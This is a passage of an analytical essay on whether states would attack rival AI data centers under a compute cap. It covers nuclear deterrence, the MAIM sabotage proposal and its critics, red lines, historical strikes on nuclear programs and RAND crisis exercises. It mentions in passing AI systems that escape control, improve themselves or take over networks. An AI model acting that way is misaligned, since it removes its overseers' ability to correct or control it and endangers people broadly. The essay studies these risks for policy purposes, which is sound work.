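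A state that already has AGI may be more likely to attack than a state without it, even though the state without it has more to fear. The owner knows that the system works and what it can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to guess. The owner might also have better cyber weapons, so an attack would take fewer resources and be more likely to succeed.

The finding implies that under a compute cap, A might attack B's data centers after finishing its own breakout, to stop B from following. If B foresees this, it has a stronger reason to strike while A is still training. The overall estimate of a low probability applies only partly to a cap, because Burdette and Demelash studied a race, not the collapse of an agreement. A new training run is normal in a race, but under a cap it would break a promise, and B could read that as evidence that conflict with A was coming anyway.

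### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Fearon returned to the subject in a 2025 chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AGI would not allow any state to conquer a country with well-protected nuclear forces, so states have much less to gain from attacking a rival's AI projects than many people assume.

Fearon's argument starts from the political effect of nuclear weapons. Until 1945, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten to destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can make that threat even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon argues that a country that grew much richer with AGI similarly could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

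To escape this situation, a state would need to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or block nearly all of them after launch. A disarming attack would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of separate steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If a hypothetical attack had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37 percent. Fearon doubts that even AGI could estimate the odds reliably, since there would be no real test to learn from.

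Fearon thinks near-perfect defense would be even harder to achieve. The other side could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the country the way traffickers smuggle drugs. A government worried about cyberattacks could further isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could put some in large lakes on their own territory. Fearon allows one exception, which is targeted mind control that one side managed to develop and use before the other.

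If he is right, nuclear weapons reduce the risk of preventive attack by making an attack more dangerous for the attacker and by limiting how much power a state loses when its rival finishes first. Neither effect would protect a country that hosted large data centers but had no nuclear weapons. An attacker would have less retaliation to fear there, unless a nuclear-armed ally took on the host's defense.

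Fearon's argument is strongest when national survival is at stake. He accepts that AGI could matter in fights over less vital territory, for example by helping China target and disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that even a modest improvement in one side's ability to strike first could add to mutual fear in an intense crisis. He thinks shorter timelines to AGI could plausibly be more destabilizing, because governments would be more likely to panic.

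Mueller warns that leaders who do not share Fearon's view might still attack out of mistaken fear. He finds some reassurance in history, since leaders usually avoid risks they recognize as large. Smaller attacks worry him more because they look safer than they are and can grow into wars nobody would have chosen at the start.

Rendall and colleagues argue that policymakers who have no experience with superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and would then be unlikely to start a war over it. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if it believed, even mistakenly, that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very fast.

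Leaders are less likely to attack a rival's data centers if they doubt that AI could be extremely powerful or dangerous. A working compute cap would probably remove much of this protection, because governments would accept costly limits on a valuable technology only if they no longer had those doubts. The leaders who signed the cap would be among those most alarmed if it collapsed. If they also believed that the prohibited system might escape control and kill people everywhere, they would have a reason to attack that Fearon's argument does not cover, because nuclear retaliation cannot deter an accident.

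### The 2026 dispute over striking data centers

In August 2026, public discussion of attacks on rivals' data centers moved from theory to policy advice. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a CNAS study by former White House national security official Jacob Stokes, examines how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it might arrive. Stokes argues that building AGI first would not automatically make either country dominant, because that country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power.

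One of Stokes's nine recommendations is that the United States should hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Others are to open diplomatic channels with allies and China, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Some press coverage made the proposed exercise sound like a plan to bomb China. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, does quote a passage in which Stokes discusses how a state that had fallen behind might sabotage the leader's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack.

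Stokes went further at an online event about a week after publication. According to the Taiwanese outlet yam News (*美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項*, 2026), he said American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need before deciding on extreme measures. He discussed options ranging from diplomacy and cyber operations to military strikes on the Chinese data centers that train and run AGI, and acknowledged that such strikes could lead to full-scale war between the two countries.

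William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, called the idea extremely reckless. He objected that the United States would risk war between two nuclear powers merely because a data center might be used for AGI. His objection concerns r as much as c, because an attacker could suffer all the harm of a war to stop AGI development that was not happening.

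Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of China's *Global Times*, argued that Beijing should treat an attack on its data centers as a declaration of war. He wanted China to retaliate against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and against targets in the United States, and to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. Hu said he aimed to prevent a war by convincing Washington that the consequences of an attack would be too severe. In the model, he was trying to raise c above the point at which an attack is worthwhile.

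Hu is a commentator, and his article does not commit the Chinese government to anything. American planners might also doubt that Beijing would attack the United States over one ruined data center, given the consequences. Mueller expects that attacks below some level of damage would carry little or no risk of nuclear retaliation, but neither side can be sure in advance what that level is. This uncertainty makes a careful government hold back, but a government more willing to take risks could still decide that its next attack will stay below that level.

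This exchange shows that a prominent think tank has proposed rehearsing the decision to intervene, although nobody in it was discussing a compute cap and both countries were free to train whatever they liked. Officials who had held such an exercise would enter a crisis knowing more about the risks, and perhaps with plans that were easier to carry out.

### How a short breakout time changes the motive

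B has a preventive motive as long as it fears what A could do with the prohibited system. It could have that motive from the first day of the cap and never act on it. When breakout takes a long time, B loses almost nothing by postponing the decision to attack, and A may never break out.

A short breakout time changes this. In the earlier response-time example, B needs about 4.5 months to detect a breakout, confirm it and decide what to do, even if it then strikes within days. If the breakout took 12 months, B would have more than seven months left to threaten, negotiate or recheck the evidence. If it took three months, the strike would come about six weeks after A had finished. To strike in time, B would have to attack on early suspicion, or even before A had started. B's motive would still be preventive, because it fears A's later strength, but the attack would be preemptive with respect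 to the breakout.

The model shows how losing that time can lead B to attack. Suppose B puts the chance of a real breakout at 40 percent, as it did after A's preparations in the crisis at sea, and attacking carries a penalty of 1. Attacking immediately is worth 5 to B, and doing nothing is worth about 4.4. If B can wait two months for inspectors to give a definite answer, and attack only if the breakout is real, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 5.5, or 5.3, ignoring the small loss from the delay. B therefore waits if it has two months and otherwise attacks, with a 60 percent chance that A was innocent.

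A knows that if B has no time to investigate, it may attack a data center that isn't being used for a breakout. A therefore has a reason to move its chips or prepare to retaliate, but either step would give B another reason to think that a breakout had begun.

B may still have time to act after this deadline, because A would have to turn the finished system into military power. B could use that time to negotiate, build its own system or attack. But by then copies of the finished model could be anywhere, so bombing the data center that trained it might achieve very little. If B expected the system to improve itself or take over B's networks within days, it would not count on having that time.

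## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

B's readiness to attack could also prevent a breakout. If A expects B to wreck any prohibited training run before it finishes, A may see no point in starting one. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a deterrence proposal on this idea. It calls the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The paper proposes MAIM for a world of open racing, but a compute cap would also need some threat to enforce it.

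### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, for fear that the rival will dominate them or lose control of the system. The methods range from covert interference with a training run, through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers, to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state would start with the mildest steps on this "escalation ladder" and climb only if its rival kept going.

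The argument for expecting restraint is that AI projects are highly exposed to sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that frontier data centers are too big and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could cut off supplies of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all of this would take so much time and effort that its owner would fall behind in the race. A government that expects its project to fail should therefore prefer to bargain.

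TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short public version of the argument, predicts that MAIM will become the default as governments recognize the danger. Its proponents still think governments would have to work to maintain it. Governments would have to tell each other which projects they would attack and how their responses would escalate. They would need spies and sabotage teams, and ways to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one. They would build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and accept some inspection. They would also refrain from hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation, which would mean deliberately leaving some of their most valuable property exposed.

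### The nuclear parallel

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded for RAND within the month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. The nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. Since nobody could tell when a rival's project had become dangerous, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The threat would also stop working if a state reached superintelligence before it was attacked, because it could use the superintelligence to block the attack.

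Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD. They see a closer comparison in American action against Iran's nuclear program, in which a state disrupts a project before it produces a weapon. They also ask less of MAIM than of MAD, since it only has to work for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. They blame the hair trigger on the race to superintelligence. They argue that states with poor intelligence about a rival's project would be tempted to attack early even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that without it they would have no agreed escalation ladder.

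That reply is fair about fear but weaker about readiness, because a government that has prepared and rehearsed an attack can launch it on thinner evidence than one that would need months to plan. MAIM would calm a crisis only if the communication it calls for prevented more mistakes than the preparations made possible, and there is no evidence either way. The comparison with Iran also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, the risk of nuclear retaliation, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

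Rehman and his co-authors raised a further objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so the threat of sabotage gives it no reason to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that sole possession of superintelligence is worth 10 to A, that an attempt lowers A's payoff by 1 through spending and damaged relations, and that sabotage stops the attempt with probability s. A expects to gain by trying whenever 10(1 − s) is greater than 1, so the threat deters A only if sabotage has more than a 90 percent chance of success.

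Hendrycks and Khoja answer, in effect, that MAIM would raise the cost of trying. A would have to spend heavily on protection, and each act of sabotage would show that B was willing to go further. If this raised the cost to 4, a 60 percent chance of sabotage would be enough to deter A. They add that if A continued anyway, B would at least learn how belligerent A was.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

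In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy list seven things that make nuclear retaliation dependable and find that MAIM lacks or may lack them. For example, a missile launch is unmistakable and comes from a known country, while AI development advances gradually and an attacker may remain anonymous. They also doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a project whose engineers can rebuild. The threat is also not obviously believable, because the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear retaliation.

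In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis is similarly doubtful. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's projects in secret, and both projects continue more slowly. He had not yet seen a scenario in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he calls the sample limited.

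Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds much the same pattern in a game-theory model for RAND. Cooperation gives the United States and China the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Adding the option of a preemptive strike makes the game less stable. In this model, sabotage is a normal part of the race rather than a threat that keeps the race from starting.

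If sabotage only causes delay, MAIM has to shift from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment. In Abecassis's terms, denial persuades a rival that its project will fail, while punishment threatens to make the rival regret even a success. Denial is usually less likely to escalate. But a delay of a few months seems a poor deterrent to a state that hopes to dominate the world, so B would probably have to threaten targets outside A's AI industry, with a much higher risk of war.

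Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They argue that A only has to expect somebody to ruin its training run. A does not have to know who did it, and B does not have to survive a first strike. A defender of the proposal, commenting beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, adds that the gap between rivals matters more than either one's absolute progress. On this view, stealing A's model is a form of sabotage because it closes the gap. That may be true in an open race, but under a cap the theft would leave two states holding the prohibited system.

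### Red lines early enough to act on

A threat of this kind needs a red line, the point at which B will act. Hendrycks gives the example of an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. MIRI's essay objects that this is about as late as B could react. The line allows autonomous programming but not autonomous AI research, and the distance between them is very short. A could also cross it in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

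Abecassis also argues that the proposal is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But without inspections, B cannot see whether A has crossed the line, so it cannot credibly threaten to respond. To get inspections, B would have to threaten something else that A values until A let the inspectors in, which amounts to blackmail.

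Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which is enough time to disrupt it. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. If all else fails, A will learn where the line is from the first mild acts of sabotage.

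But "months to years" covers nearly the whole disagreement about how long a recursion would last. If B needs six months to respond, as assumed earlier, it has a year to spare when the recursion lasts eighteen months but is three months late when it lasts three. Vague red lines also take time to work, because each side has to probe, misjudge and correct itself. The nuclear powers have had decades to do this.

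Abecassis would move the line back to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Suppose A needs fourteen months to get from gathering chips to superintelligence, and the recursion takes up the last three. The same six-month response would finish eight months before superintelligence if it began when A started gathering chips, but three months after if it began with the recursion. Like a compute cap, moving the line back gains time but requires everybody to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

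### Seeing a rival's progress

An earlier red line helps only if B can see A approach it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that B could. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply.) Spies can count chips and data centers, but progress may depend just as much on algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less infrastructure than American models.

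Arnold sees three more difficulties. A breakthrough might come faster than an intelligence agency could make sense of it. The agency would also have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier models, some of them at several sites. And spying looks hostile, because an agent who can report A's progress can often steal its methods too. Alarming but incomplete information would return both governments to Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

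Hendrycks and Khoja again attribute the danger to the AI race, and think MAIM gives states a reason to accept inspections that would reduce it. They are right that MAIM did not cause states' ignorance of rival projects. But a policy of attacking dangerous projects depends on accurate intelligence more than most policies do. Inspections under a cap would help, though they would reveal more about chips than about algorithms.

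### Putting odds on the argument

In December 2025 Delaney returned to the debate alone. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reduces MAIM to three premises about the United States and China, and gives his own probability for each:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
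- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that threats or acts of sabotage will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. Whether the world should want this is a separate question, which depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without the extra time, and how one values a future that the two powers share.

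Delaney's numbers are personal judgments about a race without a cap. Under a cap, governments already convinced of the danger and faced with a clear breach might be more willing to act. If that raised the first two probabilities to 90 and 75 percent, the overall probability would be about 40 percent. But a state that broke a cap would have knowingly accepted the risk, and might be less likely to back down. If the chance of its backing down were 40 percent instead of 60, the overall probability would fall to 27 percent, close to the original estimate.

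### What a short breakout time does to the ladder

The best argument for an escalation ladder is that each step gives A a chance to stop, but each step also takes time. In the table, B notices the first sign of a breakout after two months, as in the earlier example, and acts without waiting for confirmation. It sends an ultimatum, then interferes covertly, then launches an open cyberattack, holding a physical attack in reserve. Each step takes a month to carry out and assess. The ultimatum doesn't delay A, while the covert interference and the cyberattack each set A back by half a month. All these figures are invented.

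| A's breakout time | Time left at detection | After the ultimatum | After covert interference | After the cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 months | 9 months | 8.5 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 3 months | 2.5 months | 2 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 1 month | 0.5 months | A finishes |
| 3 months | 1 month | A finishes | – | – |

With a twelve-month breakout, B can try every milder step and still have eight months to decide whether to attack physically. With three months, it does not have time to wait for an answer to its ultimatum. It could start with covert interference and keep two weeks for a strike, but if it doubted that the interference would work, it would have reason to begin with the strike. Milder steps also warn A, which could use the time to copy its models or move chips. This all assumes that B's first sign of a breakout was correct. Taking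 six weeks to confirm it would use up B's last month before it had acted.

Sabotage that caused longer delays would ease this pressure. If covert interference delayed A by a full month, B would lose no time by trying it, and could keep trying it for as long as it worked. The mutual, low-level sabotage in Abecassis's exercises would then be an unpleasant but fairly stable way to slow a breakout. This holds only if each operation delays A for at least as long as the operation takes, and A will presumably get better at repairing the damage.

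B could also signal in peacetime by announcing that a particular violation will bring a particular attack. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explains that governments hesitate to do this because a precise threat, though easier to believe, shows the rival how far it can go without being attacked. Leaders also like to keep their freedom of action, and in the past decade both American and Russian leaders have let such threats lapse. With a short breakout time, B would have to choose between making a threat it might not want to carry out and attacking without warning.

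### Why states would harden and disperse their data centers

If B's first move may be its strongest, A can see that too and has good reason to protect its data centers before any crisis begins. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes how much there is to protect, including planned sites of 11 gigawatts in Texas and 7.2 gigawatts in Montana.

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a third in Bahrain, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers in military history. Iran was retaliating in a war rather than trying to stop a training run, so the strikes are little evidence of whether MAIM would deter anyone. They did strengthen the case for protecting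 data centers, and the same month *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urged governments to spread them over a wider area.

RAND researchers have also moved toward protecting AI facilities. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening them as part of an alternative built on restraint. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough that attacking it looks pointless. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a data center design that protects AI models from the most capable foreign states and says that builders could start on it now with proven technology.

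Delaney argues that supporters of MAIM and supporters of an American race should recommend nearly opposite policies. People who favor MAIM should build data centers in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor them and, if necessary, interfere without missiles. People who favor the race should harden data centers, learn to train models across many sites and promise severe retaliation.

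Mueller notes that a state cannot maximize both protection, which deters attack, and vulnerability, which reassures. He leans toward protection because a sturdier data center adds little to its owner's power to attack others, though the owner pays most of the cost up front. He also doubts that deliberate vulnerability would be easy to arrange for an industry as large as America's, with so many duplicate, privately owned facilities. His argument is persuasive for a race, but under a cap, protection would also let A break out safely in a data center that B cannot destroy.

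Different forms of protection affect inspection differently. Thick walls and air defenses protect a site from missiles but don't keep inspectors out, so B could still monitor a hardened site, though it would have fewer ways to respond to what it found. Dispersal makes a cap harder to verify. If A splits 100,000 chips among a hundred buildings, inspectors must visit all of them, and each is small enough to pass for something else. Secrecy hides a site from both inspectors and attackers. A cap could reasonably permit hardening and restrict dispersal and secrecy. B's remaining deterrent against a hardened site would then be its own ability to resume training, which has all the problems of latency.

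Even permitted hardening is awkward to begin, because it can take years to complete, and during that time the site is still vulnerable and A appears to B to be preparing for something. The safest time to agree on what protection is allowed would be before the cap starts.

### Enforcing a cap or replacing one

The idea of deterring AI development by threatening attack predates MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called in TIME for an international moratorium on frontier AI and said that its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. MIRI's essay opens with that proposal. Yudkowsky's threat would enforce an agreement, whereas MAIM in its minimal form does not require one.

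A's position would be quite different with an agreement than without one, even if the weapons were identical. Under an agreement, A knows what it must not do and that B has accepted the same limit, and inspectors can confirm that A complies. Without one, A has to guess how much progress B will tolerate, and if A stops, B may take the lead. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead, but he expects that a China worried enough to attack would also accept limits on itself.

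Hendrycks and Khoja would not treat MAIM and an agreement as rivals. They say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, and they think fear of sabotage could push wary states to accept both. It might, but Abecassis's circle is hardest to escape at the start, when there are no inspectors. If the agreement comes first, inspectors are already in place and states can base threats on what they find.

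An agreement adds less credibility to a threat against a nuclear power, which could retaliate even if the treaty permitted the sabotage. In a crisis, a threat meant to enforce an agreement can also quickly become a threat without verification. If A expels the inspectors, B still has its target list and sabotage teams but can no longer check what A is doing, and A has no way to prove that it should be left alone.

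## What history and exercises show about striking first

B's target list and sabotage teams would be dangerous only if B might use them. States have often been in B's position, facing an enemy that seemed about to attack or a rival that seemed close to getting a nuclear weapon, and they have usually not struck first.

### How few wars were preemptive

In a 1995 article, *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, the political scientist Dan Reiter counted the wars that began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. He found only three among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Even these three are arguable. Anyone who agrees with Copeland about Germany's motives would exclude the First World War, and some historians would exclude the 1967 war.

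Reiter thought the political damage from shooting first often holds governments back. On 6 October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, knew that Egypt and Syria would attack within hours. Her chief of staff wanted to bomb Syria first, but she refused because Israel would need American help and might not get it if it had started the war. Israel suffered heavy losses but survived. In terms of Schelling's game, even an almost certain attack did not justify striking first, because striking first also carried a large penalty.

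Reiter's count of preemptive wars is good evidence that fear of attack rarely causes a war by itself, but it is weaker evidence about a compute cap. It omits both crises in which a government nearly attacked and anything like a breakout, since a state that resumes training has not started a war. Most attacks on data centers would also fall outside the count, because they would respond to a longer-term threat rather than an imminent military attack. Attacks on nuclear programs are a closer match for attacks on data centers.

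### Who attacks nuclear programs

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) was the first large statistical study of attacks on nuclear programs. Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a state that did not yet have nuclear weapons. They then examined how these pairs of states differed from all others.

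States attacked nuclear programs, or considered it, mainly because they feared what the other state would do with a bomb. They were more likely to do so if they had fought the target before or if its government was highly authoritarian. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them, according to the 2009 version of the paper by Fuhrmann and Kreps. Another team later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for past violent conflict. The link with past violence is clear, but its strength is uncertain because the estimate has a wide margin of error.

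These results fit the part of Burdette and Demelash's framework that concerns whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. They are discouraging for a compute cap between the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea and have very different political systems. But the data group attacks that were only considered with attacks that were carried out, so they are better evidence of why governments ask for a plan than of why they approve it.

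The consequences an attacker expects to face seem to matter more at that last step. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, gives them more weight than the 2009 paper did. He writes that the United States did not attack Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. India gave up a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because its officials feared condemnation abroad.

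The table shows some of the best-known cases outside a wider war. Most come from Fuhrmann's survey, which he wrote before the attacks on Iran.

| Years | Possible attacker | Target | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–64 | United States | China | No | No attack |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Yes | No attack |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | No | Attack |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan | No | No attack |
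| 1994 | United States | North Korea | No | No attack |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | No | Attack |
| 2025 | Israel and United States | Iran | No | Attack |

Syria is close to a controlled comparison, because two governments considered bombing the same reactor and made different choices. Israel's prime minister asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but he declined because he expected severe political damage from attacking a sovereign country without warning or an announced reason. Israel, which borders Syria and had fought it several times, bombed the reactor itself.

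Israel attacked Iraq's nuclear program in 1981 and Syria's in 2007, although both countries had long breakout times. It did so because each program depended on one exposed facility that was not yet operating, and waiting would have made the attack harder. In the crisis at sea, by contrast, B attacks because it has run out of time to investigate. The Israeli strikes suggest that the temptation to attack may be greatest early, when a rival's project still has a single weak point, and may fade as the rival acquires more sites. A compute cap would begin with hundreds of AI facilities already built, so no single raid would do what the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor did.

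Attackers have also destroyed less than they hoped. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's nuclear program, but set production back by only a few months. In the 1991 Gulf War, many American bombs missed Iraq's nuclear sites, and the United States did not bomb some sites because it did not know about them. Inspections under a cap would make an attacker less likely to overlook a declared data center.

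The North Korean case seems most similar to a cap that is breaking down. IAEA inspectors found irregularities and asked for special inspections. North Korea then announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, then the American defense secretary, later said that he and his colleagues had been prepared to risk a war to stop the program. The dispute brought the United States close to attacking, but there was still time to negotiate, and a 1994 deal froze the program for several years.

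### Why Washington let China build the bomb

In January 1963, President Kennedy's national security adviser told the director of the CIA that China's nuclear program and Cuba were the two issues foremost in the president's mind. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to reconstruct what the administration considered doing about the Chinese program.

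The Kennedy administration's options for stopping China's nuclear program included air strikes, covert raids by Taiwanese saboteurs and attacks with tactical nuclear weapons. Kennedy's aides and CIA officials discussed preventive action with senior officials from Taiwan, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research institute in Washington. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would act against the program or accept American action, but the Soviets were not interested. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had an attack in mind.

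A State Department study questioned whether a Chinese bomb would change much. As The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) recounts, the study argued that American nuclear forces would remain far superior even if China built intercontinental missiles. It predicted that China would keep probing its borders and supporting revolutions abroad, and concluded that "present policies require no change". Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it favorably. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb the next month.

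The title of The Diplomat's article gives one study a lot of credit, since Washington also had military and diplomatic reasons to hold back. The study's argument still matters because, in the model of preventive war, it put Δ, the loss of future strength, close to zero. Once officials believed that, they had little reason to attack even a country that could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

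A similar study could calm a government that feared a rival's breakout, but it would be harder to write. By 1964 officials had nearly twenty years of experience with nuclear weapons and could roughly predict the effects of a few Chinese bombs, whereas nobody has seen the AI system that a cap would prohibit.

### Iran and the meaning of a short breakout time

Officials discussed Iran's breakout time in public for years before anyone attacked, so Iran is the best available test of whether a short breakout time leads states to strike first.

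In early 2023, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at about twelve days. By May 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it was probably less than a week. The IAEA estimated that by mid-June Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

Making the material for a nuclear weapon would have taken Iran days, but building a usable weapon would have taken months or more. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building one.

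Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The United States bombed three of Iran's main nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could have built a weapon within a year and perhaps within months. President Trump dismissed Gabbard's assessment and said Iran had been very close to having a weapon.

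Iran's breakout time was already short in 2023, but Israel did not attack until more than two years later, which suggests that a short breakout time was not enough to cause an attack. The biggest change in that period was that attacking became less risky for Israel. In the autumn of 2024 Israel killed the leader of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally on Israel's border, and damaged Iran's air defenses. Netanyahu said he ordered preparations against the nuclear program that November. Iran's stock of enriched uranium was also growing, and Israel said it had new evidence of work on a weapon, so urgency may have played some part. But the short breakout time looks more like a standing reason to consider an attack, and a convenient public justification for one, than the reason for its timing.

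Two governments lived with an Iranian breakout time of days or weeks without rushing to strike, which is somewhat reassuring. They could wait partly because they expected to detect a dash for a bomb early and then have months to respond before Iran had a usable weapon. A government that thought a rival's AI system would be decisive as soon as it was finished could not count on those months.

In a leaked early assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had set the program back by only a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years.

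The strikes also made the program harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025 and kept inspectors out of the enrichment sites that Israel and the United States had bombed through the end of the year. The agency could no longer verify where the 440 kilograms were. Iran's breakout time was probably longer than before, but estimates of it were much less certain.

The June strikes did not settle the matter, and by March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. The nuclear program was only one of the issues in that war, so we can't conclude from the timing that the loss of inspections led to it. If B bombed one of A's data centers under a compute cap, A would have a strong reason to expel inspectors from the others.

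### What RAND's exercises found

The cases of Iraq, Syria and Iran did not involve a race to build AI, so researchers have to simulate crises to study how officials might react to one. RAND's Day After AGI exercises are two-hour sessions in which players act as the cabinet-level committee that advises an American president on national security. Girven, a RAND researcher, reported 52 sessions covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, or about thirteen players a session. RAND now says it has run hundreds of sessions.

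Many of the scenarios have little to do with rival states. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games about mass unemployment and other economic disruption.

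*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to a breakout. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. They discuss the courses of action their staffs propose. Then a leading American company says it has already crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support. The players have to decide what to recommend to the president without being sure that either claim is true.

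Players disagreed most about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response and took more seriously options that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried less about AI as a threat to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

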